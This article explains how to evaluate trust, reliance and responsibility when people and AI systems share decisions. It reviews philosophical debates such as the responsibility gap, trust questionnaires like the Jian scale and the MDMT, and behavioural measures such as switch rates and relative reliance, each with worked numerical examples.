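# Evaluating trust and responsibility when people and AI systems share decisions

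## What trust and responsibility mean when a person and an AI decide together

A decision is shared when its outcome depends on both a person's judgement or action and an AI system's output or action. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, or a programmer approves commands that an AI has drafted. Evaluators have to determine whether the person relies on the system about as much as it deserves (trust) and who should answer for a bad outcome (responsibility).

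Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in machines since the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) traces the subject back to early computer-based decision aids, whose users tended to follow the advice even when it was clearly wrong. Other accidents happened because operators disregarded control systems that were giving them sound information. The debate about responsibility for learning machines is more recent, and much of it responds to Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

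### Four ways of sharing a decision

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. For example, a car's navigation system suggests a route, and the driver chooses whether to take it. The suggestion has no effect until the driver acts, and relying on the system means following its suggestion.

Sometimes the AI proposes actions and the person approves them. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks) drafts a command to delete a folder, then waits for the programmer to click "yes". The action still needs the programmer's approval, but the programmer is reacting to a single finished proposal and may have already reviewed dozens of others that morning.

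In a third arrangement, the AI acts while the person watches and can take over, as when a car keeps its own lane on the motorway under a driver's supervision. Whatever the car does takes effect unless the driver steps in, so the driver relies on it by doing nothing, which can look the same as inattention to an observer.

Finally, the AI may decide most cases itself and pass the hard ones to a person. A bank's fraud software, for example, clears most card payments in a fraction of a second and sends the doubtful ones to an analyst. Whoever set the threshold for sending a payment to the analyst decided in advance how far the bank relies on the software for the payments the analyst never sees.

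*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes finer distinctions based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and asks for help when they want it, while an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. These roles don't exactly match the four arrangements. A driver who can seize the wheel has more power than the essay's observer, and its "approver" covers both the programmer who signs off a deletion and an analyst who hears only about cases the software could not settle. The essay's main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, still applies to the four arrangements. A developer can run the same agent, with the same model and tools, at any of the five levels. So when a person had little influence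 on an outcome, it is worth asking who designed the job that way. The essay also lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for approvers.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI system, the expectation, under some risk, that it will do well what the person relies on it for. Reliance is behaviour, which means acting on the system's output or letting the system act. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually does the job. A person over-relies when they accept wrong output and under-relies when they reject right output.

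*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance, which is acting on the supposition that something will do a certain thing. Reliance in this sense requires very little inner life. People rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides, sometimes without noticing.

The two definitions of trust that researchers cite most often describe different things. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", based on an expectation about what that party will do. The engineers Lee and See (2004) define it as an attitude, the view that the other party will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) compares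 the definitions and concludes that they describe successive stages of one process. The person first forms a view of how good the system is, which is what Lee and See call trust. The person then weighs that view against the risks of the situation and becomes willing or unwilling to depend on the system. Mayer and colleagues use "trust" to mean this willingness.

Under the 1995 definition, the willingness must hold whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other, which fits shared decisions awkwardly. A driver who is willing to let the car steer only because her foot is over the brake might not count as trusting it. Trust defined as an attitude is easier to work with, since an evaluator can ask about the attitude separately and then observe what the person does.

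People's trust in a system often doesn't match their use of it. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but stays on her usual road. Conversely, someone lost at night in a strange city may think poorly of the device but follow every instruction because they have no better option. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information helped users match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

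Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness, but the term began with two meanings. Bauhs and Cooke defined calibration as a relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability. In the same year, Lee and Moray defined it as a correspondence between the user's trust and the automation's capability. Mehrotra and colleagues find that researchers still have no agreed definition of "appropriate trust", so a reader of any study that reports it should check whether the study measured reliance, which is a behaviour, or trust, which is an attitude.

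The difference matters because a person can have calibrated trust in an AI and still rely on it badly. Suppose a navigation system picks the faster of two routes on 70 mornings in 100, and the driver believes exactly that. Her trust is perfectly calibrated. On her own she would pick the faster route on 80 mornings, but she underestimates herself and thinks it would be 60. So she follows the system every day and takes the slower route on 30 mornings instead of 20. Wisniewski and colleagues make the same point without a numerical example, and add that a different attitude to risk can also lead a well-informed person to the worse choice. Appropriate reliance, meaning following the AI when that is the better choice and not following it when it isn't, therefore needs its own test.

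### Trusting an AI, or only relying on it

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting an AI at all. Their argument goes back to Baier. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance by how people feel when things go wrong. People are disappointed when something they merely relied on fails them, but they can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, because they were counting on that person's good will.

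*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction between trust and reliance to machines. In Ryan's analysis, trusting someone to do something involves confidence that they will do it, a belief that they are competent, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about why they will do it. An AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. "Rational" accounts, which treat trust as a prediction from past performance, require only these three, but Ryan thinks they describe reliance rather than trust. He illustrates this with a borrowed example of an employer who treats the women on his staff fairly only because he fears legal sanctions. The women may find him reliable, but if they know his reasons, he cannot betray them, because they never trusted him.

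Ryan argues that an AI lacks the right kind of motive to be trusted. Affective accounts of trust require the trusted party to act out of good will, but an AI feels nothing for the person who depends on it. Normative accounts require the trusted party to understand a commitment and to be an appropriate target of blame for breaking it. Ryan compares AI to a computer that won't start or a dog that tears up the sofa, which can let their owner down but can't betray her. The European Commission's expert group on AI wanted both the technology and the people behind it to be trustworthy. Ryan fears that calling the technology trustworthy helps companies avoid responsibility for what their products do.

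The best reply is that trust involves more than prediction, but the extra ingredient doesn't have to be a motive. Kelp and Simion (2024) argue in *Trustworthy AI* that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. In their view, an AI's function sets standards it ought to meet, just as a heart ought to pump blood. They use an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day. The others may predict that he will bring sandwiches tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them any, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he comes without. Trust involves the stronger expectation that someone *ought* to do something. If that is the only difference between trust and prediction, people can hold a diagnostic system to such an expectation, since its function is to detect tumours. Kelp and Simion add that people commonly talk of trusting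 their cars, and that patients who don't trust a good diagnostic system may refuse to rely on it and come to harm.

A well-known objection is that a video site's recommender system could fulfil its function of keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would then be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. That seems right, and it is useful advice for evaluators, who should always ask what a system is trustworthy at. A stopped heart raises a harder problem. It has failed to do what hearts ought to do, yet its owner would hardly call this betrayal. The argument from functions shows that an AI can fall short of a standard, but it does not show that the AI owes anybody anything, which is the claim Ryan denied.

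The dispute over whether AI can be trusted matters less for measurement than its length suggests. Both sides accept that people can have confidence in a system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its errors, and Lee and See's definition of trust requires nothing more. Ferrario goes further and makes reliance the basic notion, treating trust as a quantity that is higher when a person relies appropriately on the AI while spending less effort on monitoring it. Ryan's argument matters for responsibility, because if a machine cannot betray anyone, a person with a grievance has to hold someone else responsible.

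### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous a word as "trust". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with liability, role-responsibility and causality, and that calling someone responsible can refer to a past fault or a future duty. A hypothetical incident can show how four of these meanings each apply to a different party.

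Matthias describes a program that searches biopsy samples for lung cancer cells, for use in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers have tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, which also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose a clinic installs it and requires one physician to confirm every positive result before treatment starts. A distant laboratory re-reads the positive samples for her. Then the clinic's manager, who has seen the false-alarm figures, cancels the laboratory's contract to save money. The physician protests, but she has no training in pathology and can only sign off on the program's results. Later, the program marks healthy cells as cancer, she signs, and the patient loses part of a lung.

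*Role responsibility*, the duties that a person or organisation receives in advance, belonged to the physician: confirming the result was her job. *Causal responsibility* is how far a party's own contribution determined the outcome, something that researchers can express as a number. Between the physician and the program it lay almost wholly with the program, because she would have signed whatever it reported. *Moral responsibility*, being a fitting target of blame or praise, falls mainly on the manager, who knew the danger and removed the safeguard. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment for harm, and it may fall on the company that owns the clinic, even if its directors had never heard of the contract, since many legal systems make employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work. (A duty to compensate can also be purely moral, with no law behind it, as Königs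 (2022) observes in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*.)

A report that names the physician as "the responsible person" would be true in one sense and badly misleading in the others.

### The responsibility gap

In the clinic there was at least a manager to blame, but Matthias argues that learning machines cause harms for which nobody is to blame.

1. A person can justly bear responsibility for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and had control, in the sense of being free to choose among suitable alternatives.
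2. With ordinary machines, control has a known address. The operating manual states what the machine will do, so an operator who runs it accordingly answers for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, in response to surroundings that its maker never saw. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned from its numerical weights, and a system that learns by trial and error must make errors in order to improve.
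4. So neither maker nor operator can predict or control what the machine does in a particular case.
5. Often no supervisor can make up for this, because the machine is too fast, or has information that the supervisor lacks, or works where there is no expert.
6. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the work.

It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of machine actions. Matthias gives the example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. A statistical guarantee about how lifts perform in general doesn't establish who is responsible for this failure.

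The third premise is somewhat dated, since many of today's systems keep their weights fixed between releases. The fourth premise still holds, because their makers cannot read those weights or foresee each output. The step from "nobody controlled this action" to "nobody is responsible for it" is more vulnerable. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. The manufacturer would then be responsible for creating a risk, which does not require control over what happened in the particular half hour.

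Königs builds on this point. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a case, in which the machine's autonomy excuses conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine. He does not rule gaps out, but he thinks it is unclear when they occur. He also thinks they would be harmless, because careless people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment, so they would still have reason to take care.

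Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that the gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility for the harm traces back to some human, there is no gap. If it traces back to no one and machines are not fit to bear it, the demand for a culprit was unfounded, so there is still no gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly conclude that no one is to blame for some harms, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest.

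Matthias's paper lends this some support. He discusses a technician who steers a rover on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. It is unclear why the lift should be different. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) raise a related doubt. They argue that humans also have limited knowledge of what they are doing and limited control over it, so these limits cannot be what sets AI apart.

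Still, the second half of Tigard's dilemma grants Matthias's central claim, that no one is responsible, and disputes only whether anyone was entitled to expect otherwise. An injured patient may see little difference between the two positions. Königs has the better argument, but he simplifies it by supposing that one engineer designed, built and operated the vehicle alone. In real arrangements, a developer, a buyer, a manager who sets the thresholds and a person at the screen share the work, and each of them may have been only slightly careless. Königs sets this "problem of many hands" aside because it also arises without AI. It is probably the more common difficulty in practice, and it is one reason some writers would rather secure meaningful human control in advance than look for someone to blame afterwards.

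### Why one measurement cannot stand in for the other

A person can rely on an AI system well and still be blamed for the result, so evaluators need to assess reliance and blame separately. Suppose a radiologist would judge 88 scans in 100 correctly without help, and she works with software that gets 95 right. She records an initial judgement before she sees the software's output. She can't tell which of its answers are wrong, so she follows it whenever it contradicts her. This reduces her errors from 12 to 5 per 100 scans. But one of the five is a tumour that she recorded in her initial judgement and then dismissed on the software's advice. The patient's family will blame her, and her hospital may too, even though following the software reduced her errors overall.

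Her colleague's software gets only 80 out of 100 right, and he signs whatever it produces, so he makes 20 errors instead of the 12 he would have made without it. Most are false alarms that a follow-up scan corrects a few weeks later, and no one asks who signed the first report.

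## Measuring trust by asking people

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use a questionnaire.

A trust questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, such as "The system is reliable". The person rates each item on a numbered scale, and the evaluator averages the ratings. Several items work better than one because people interpret words differently, and averaging cancels out some of these differences.

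### The Jian scale

The most popular questionnaire by far is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. They asked university students to rate how closely various words related to trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems, according to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023). They then sorted the words into clusters and based the 12 items on those clusters. Five items are negative ("The system is deceptive") and seven are positive ("I am confident in the system"). Respondents rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

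Under the original scoring, the evaluator subtracts the rating for each distrust item from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then averages all 12 numbers. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues did this because, in their data, the two correlated at about −.95, where −1 would mean that one fell at a constant rate as the other rose.

People with very different views of a system can get the same single score. Suppose an employee has just started using a chatbot and has no real opinion of it, so she gives every item a 2. Her score is (5 × 6 + 7 × 2) / 12, or 3.67. A colleague has used the chatbot for months. He trusts it to draft letters but has caught it inventing references, so he gives every positive item a 4, four of the negative items a 5 and the last one a 4. His score is (4 × 3 + 4 + 7 × 4) / 12, also 3.67, even though she needs an introduction to the chatbot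 and he needs a better one. If the evaluator averages the positive and negative items separately, she has 2 for trust and 2 for distrust, while he has 4 and 4.8.

### How researchers validate a scale

Validation means checking that a scale measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers usually start with reliability, particularly whether the items agree with each other. The standard statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For k items, it equals k/(k − 1) × (1 − A/B), where A is the sum of the variances of the individual items and B is the variance of people's total scores. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, B is much larger than A and alpha approaches 1. Values above .80 count as good.

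Researchers use factor analysis to check whether a scale's items measure only one thing, which a high alpha does not prove. The analysis tests how many underlying attitudes explain the pattern of answers. Scharowski and colleagues did this for the Jian scale with 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and one of the two systems failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as saying that the sky is brown.

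A model with one factor fitted the answers badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below .06, was .157. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust lowered it to .103, still too high, though two other measures of fit reached their targets. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, a much weaker correlation than in the original study. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report separate scores for trust and distrust and never to combine them.

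They admit that the two factors might come from the wording, since people sometimes misread negative items or skim them. An Australian team that validated the scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two factors and raised the same doubt, but kept using a single average. Reporting two scores is safer, because readers can calculate the single score from them but not the reverse.

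Researchers also check whether trust scores change with the quality of the system. In the video experiment, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and the results for the car were similar. The bad chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and few real systems fail that obviously, so the result doesn't show that the scale would detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%.

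The last check, which researchers call measurement invariance, is whether a score means the same thing in different groups. An analyst fits the same factor model to each group and tests whether the items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way, and whether people with the same attitude give the same ratings. Without this check, a half-point gap between two countries might only mean that people in one country avoid the ends of a scale. Both validation studies recruited only people in the United States, so they don't show whether scores are comparable across countries.

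### Criticisms of the Jian scale

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale, which by their count at least 100 reports had used unaltered, skews answers towards the positive end. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparisons are safer, such as when the same people rate two versions of a system on the same form, because the skew should affect both ratings.

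The scale's development is also questionable. Expert reviewers point out in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) that Jian and colleagues tested words but published statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. It is unclear whether they tested the statements.

Many researchers then change the wording again to suit their own system. Even swapping "the system" for "the AI" could matter, because people judge a technology partly by its name. Scharowski and colleagues made this swap, so their results support the "AI" version.

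### Separating competence from moral qualities

A patient might think that a diagnostic app is accurate and also suspect that it steers people towards expensive tests. The Jian scale has an item about integrity, but its scores mix integrity with performance. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, keeps them apart. People rate how well single words or short phrases describe a system, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). The first version has 16 items in four groups:

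| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |
| Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |

The evaluator averages each group of items separately. People can answer "Does Not Fit" for any item, for example if they find it absurd to call software "sincere". The evaluator leaves these answers out of the average but should report how many there were, because if half the users choose "Does Not Fit" for every moral item, the moral score describes only the other half.

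In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested whether the four groups of items measure different things. They had 759 people read about a robot, rate it, learn that its behaviour had changed, and rate it again. In one story, a robot that chose airport passengers for pat-downs began to ignore the airport's procedures. Reliable and Capable scores rose and fell together, as did Ethical and Sincere scores, rather than each score responding mainly to its own kind of news. This was partly because the stories about capability and sincerity hardly changed anyone's ratings.

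A second version of the MDMT has 20 items and adds a Benevolence score. Malle and Ullman (2023) report in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* that, in a later experiment, its five scores responded differently to different kinds of information, with information about kindness moving the Benevolence score most. Still, analyses of people's ratings usually yield only two factors. An evaluator can reasonably use the MDMT to separate trust in a system's performance from trust in its morals, but should be wary of reading much into a gap between the "ethical" and "sincere" scores.

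### A short scale for repeated use

Few people will fill in 12 items every day. The Australian team therefore picked out the three items of the Jian scale that performed best in their data:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant."
- "The AI assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the AI assistant."

People rate the items from 1 to 7, and the evaluator averages the ratings. In two experiments with about 180 people each, the short scale worked much like the full one. Its scores differed between good and poor performance, and also between fair and unfair behaviour, even though none of its items mentions fairness. A low score therefore cannot show whether performance or fairness is the problem. The short scale also has no negative items, so it cannot separate distrust from a lack of trust.

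Scores on both scales strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the AI's recommendations. But participants were only reading about an imaginary assistant, and they stated their intentions moments after reporting their trust. The team acknowledges that intentions and behaviour can differ. The short scale is meant for repeated use, but each participant answered it only once, so the experiments don't show how well it works when people answer it repeatedly.

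### What to ask, and when

Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found that many experiments did not fully build the definition of trust into their design. Their guidelines recommend giving participants something to lose, paying attention to first impressions, and letting people use the system long enough for trust to develop. In a workplace, it makes sense to ask people how much they trust a system before they first use it, after a few weeks, and after an update or a serious error, because an evaluator can't tell from a single rating at the end whether trust was always low or fell recently.

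People who are asked about their trust too often start to answer without thinking. For this reason, Malle and Ullman use a 10-item form of the MDMT for repeated ratings. Frequent ratings are mainly useful if the evaluator wants to model how trust changes with experience.

The evaluator must also decide whether to ask about the system as a whole or about a single output. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did both. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Some participants also saw how uncertain the model was, in one of three formats. Among those who saw no uncertainty information, average confidence in the model's answer was 4.20 out of 5 when it was right and 2.80 when it was wrong. Participants could look things up first, so the ratings partly reflect their own checking. The final questionnaire,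 about the whole system, showed no significant differences between the formats, so on its own it would have missed a difference in behavior. People who saw the uncertainty of each reasoning step clicked on the model's links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information.

Evaluators can also ask people to estimate how accurate an AI system is. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants rated statements such as "I trust the AI" and estimated the AI's accuracy. Unlike a trust rating, an accuracy estimate has a correct answer, so an evaluator can check it against the system's record. If users think a system is right 95% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, they overestimate its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

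Estimates for single outputs reveal even more. Suppose two fraud analysts each review 50 alerts, of which 40 are correct. The first gives every alert an 80% chance of being correct. The second gives 40 alerts a 95% chance, and 38 of these are correct; she gives the other 10 a 20% chance, and 2 of these are correct. Both would correctly say that the system is right 80% of the time, but only the second knows which alerts to double-check.

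Asking people how accurate they think a system is cannot replace asking whether they trust it. Two doctors may agree that a system is right 90% of the time, but one may distrust it because its errors are missed tumours.

### Whether asking changes behaviour

Psychologists have found that answering questions about a behaviour can change the behaviour, which they call the question-behaviour effect. If a trust questionnaire made people warier of an AI, it would distort the reliance the evaluator wanted to observe.

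Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, found no evidence that answering a trust questionnaire changes how people use an AI. In their study, 149 people judged patterns in abstract figures with AI support, in two blocks. They answered a trust questionnaire, which varied in length, before either the first or the second block. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. People's behaviour matched the reliability figure they had been given for the AI, and their stated trust correlated only weakly with it.

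The experiment had 149 people in four groups, so it could have missed a small effect. It also provides little evidence about workplaces where people are asked the same question every morning. But it gives evaluators no good reason to avoid asking about trust once or twice. A cautious evaluator can leave a random group of users unasked and compare their behaviour with that of the others.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

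Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) also found a weak link between trust and behaviour in an online experiment, reported in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and to decide whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw an AI prediction for each student, which was right in 11 cases and wrong in 4. The AI was simulated, with answers fixed in advance, and participants got no feedback until the end.

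The 298 people in the analysis fell into four groups. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately (a one-step workflow), and the other half had to record an initial judgement first (a two-step workflow). About half the people in each workflow also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction. Everyone filled in a trust questionnaire after the last case.

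Stated trust correlated at only .25 with how often people agreed with the AI, and equally weakly with the switch rate, or how often people in the two-step groups changed their answer when the AI disagreed with them. A correlation of .25 means that trust accounts for about 6% of the variation in behaviour. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct and that evaluators should measure both.

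The conclusion is probably right, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. With only 15 decisions per person, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 11 percentage points in people's agreement rates, and the actual standard deviation was 12.5. Much of the variation between people may therefore have been luck, which no questionnaire could predict. Better evidence is that some factors affected trust but not reliance. For example, people who said they knew more about the subject reported more trust in the AI, but they did not follow it significantly more often.

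Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues found no evidence of this, and people in their two-step groups accepted wrong predictions significantly more often. They suggest that people who had already thought hard about a case were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions and nothing real was at stake, so it is too early to say that two-step workflows generally make over-reliance worse. But an evaluator should not assume that recording an initial judgement protects people from bad advice.

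The workflow's effect on trust also varied with whether people saw explanations. Among those who did, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with the two-step workflow and 3.09 with the one-step workflow. Without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25. A company that tests explanations in one workflow and launches its product with the other could easily get a different result.

### Using a questionnaire in a deployed system

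Questionnaires are most useful for explaining behaviour that an evaluator has already seen. Suppose that the logs from two hospital wards look identical, with nurses on each ward dismissing 60% of the alerts from a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On the first ward, the nurses rate the system as unreliable and guess that a third of its alerts are correct, when the true figure is two thirds. They underestimate the system and rely on it too little, so showing them its record might help. On the second ward, trust is high and the estimates are accurate, but the nurses say that the alerts arrive during the medication round. Better information about accuracy would not help them.

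A questionnaire can also reveal disuse early, for example when new staff distrust a tool before they have tried it. It can show which groups of users have concerns, provided that each group understands the scale in the same way. In the student-support experiment, though, the groups that differed in trust did not differ in reliance, so evaluators who find a gap in trust scores still have reason to look at behaviour.

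Even a high trust score can't show that a system deserves trust or that people catch its mistakes. If every nurse rates their trust in the sepsis system 7 out of 7, the system may be excellent, or the nurses may have stopped checking it.

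## Measuring reliance from what people do

To find out whether nurses still check an alert system they trust, an evaluator has to see what they do when an alert is wrong. This requires a log that records, for each case, what the person thought, what the AI system's output was and how things turned out.

### What to log

The measures in this section need most of the following for each case:

- the person's initial judgement and how sure they are of it
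- the AI's output, and its confidence if it gives one
- the person's final decision
- the time the person took, before and after the output appeared
- the outcome, meaning the right answer as someone later established it

The initial judgement is the most troublesome item. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether a person changed her mind or would have given the same answer anyway. But asking for it adds work and may change behaviour. In the student-support experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who answered first accepted wrong predictions more often. A workplace that doesn't normally ask for initial judgements could collect them for a random sample of cases.

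Decision times make behaviour easier to interpret. If someone confirms each output a second after it appears, even when it conflicts with her own judgement, she is probably not comparing it with anything. Slow decisions are less clear, because she may have been checking carefully or may have been interrupted. Organisations often learn the outcomes of only some decisions, and leaving out the rest can distort every figure below.

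This kind of log suits cases where the AI advises and the person decides. But a programmer who approves an agent's commands has rarely thought of a different command himself, so there may be no initial judgement to record. The log can still show which commands he approved, edited or refused, and which of them did damage.

### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

Suppose an inspector decides whether each of 1,000 welds is defective. She examines each weld and records an initial judgement. Then she sees an AI's analysis of a photograph of the weld and makes her final decision. An ultrasonic test later determines whether each weld was defective.

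| Before she sees the AI's output | Cases | She switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 660 | – |
| Only the inspector is right | 90 | 27 |
| Only the AI is right | 190 | 114 |
| Both are wrong | 60 | – |

She always keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it, so her final decisions are right in 660 + 63 + 114 = 837 cases, or 83.7%. The AI helps her, since she would have scored 75% on her own. But the AI alone would have scored 85%, so the factory would have had 13 more correct decisions if she had accepted every answer the AI gave.

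The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the AI's output. Here it is (660 + 60 + 114 + 27) / 1,000, or 86.1%. This doesn't by itself show that the inspector relies heavily on the AI. In 720 of those 861 cases, she had already reached the same decision before seeing the output, so she would have agreed with the AI 72% of the time without it.

The switch rate is a better guide to whether the AI affects the person. It is the share of initial disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer. Here it is (114 + 27) / 280, or 50.4%.

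The agreement rate and the switch rate don't depend on who was right. Suppose the inspector still made 141 switches, but in different cases. If she switched to the AI's answer in all 90 disagreements where she was right and in 51 where the AI was right, her final accuracy would be 71.1%, worse than with no AI. If she made all 141 switches where the AI was right, her accuracy would be 89.1%. The agreement rate would be 86.1% and the switch rate 50.4% in both cases.

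For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the advice and the initial judgement:

|final decision − initial judgement| / |advice − initial judgement|

If the inspector expects a repair to take 10 hours, the AI estimates 20 and she settles on 14, she has moved 4 of the 10 hours towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the initial judgement. If the AI had estimated 11 hours and she had answered 12, the weight would have been 2. On yes-or-no questions, each disagreement can score only 0 or 1, so the average weight equals the switch rate. Like the switch rate, the weight does not measure whether the advice was good.

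### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the reliance pair

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the person accepted. The AI was wrong about 150 welds, and the inspector's final decision matched it in 87 of them, so her rate is 58%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejected. She rejected 76 out of 850, or 8.9%. By these measures, she appears to trust the AI far too much.

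But she had made 60 of those 87 errors herself before she saw the AI's output. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that leave such cases out and consider only disagreements:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 114/190, or 60%.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is 63/90, or 70%.

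The inspector turned down 76 corrections and accepted only 27 new errors, so the diagnosis is now the opposite. Her main problem is relying on the AI too little.

Both sets of figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the inspector's job. If the factory employs her as a safeguard, it needs to know that she misses 58% of the AI's errors, including those she had already made herself. If it bought the AI to improve her decisions, it needs to know what she does when the AI disagrees with her.

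The two figures are only informative together. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% for relative AI reliance and 0% for relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A person who switches at random, however often, will get two figures that add up to about 100%. The inspector's add up to 130%, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

These figures can be uncertain even when the log is large. Relative self-reliance here depends on only 90 of the 1,000 cases. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from about 61% to 79%, so a rise from 70% to 75% after a training course could easily be due to chance.

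### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments published since 2018. They searched two databases, got 729 results and kept 22 studies. These were all peer-reviewed full papers in which people made decisions with an AI and the researchers measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

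Raees and Papangelis sort these studies into three views. Ten studies use the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the AI's output. Another ten use the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two use the dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues developed to study whether a technology leads people to better or worse decisions. The table shows how each view classifies the eight possible sequences, with the inspector's cases added.

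| Initial judgement | AI output | Final decision | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 60 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 76 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
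| wrong | right | right | 114 | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 27 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 63 | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
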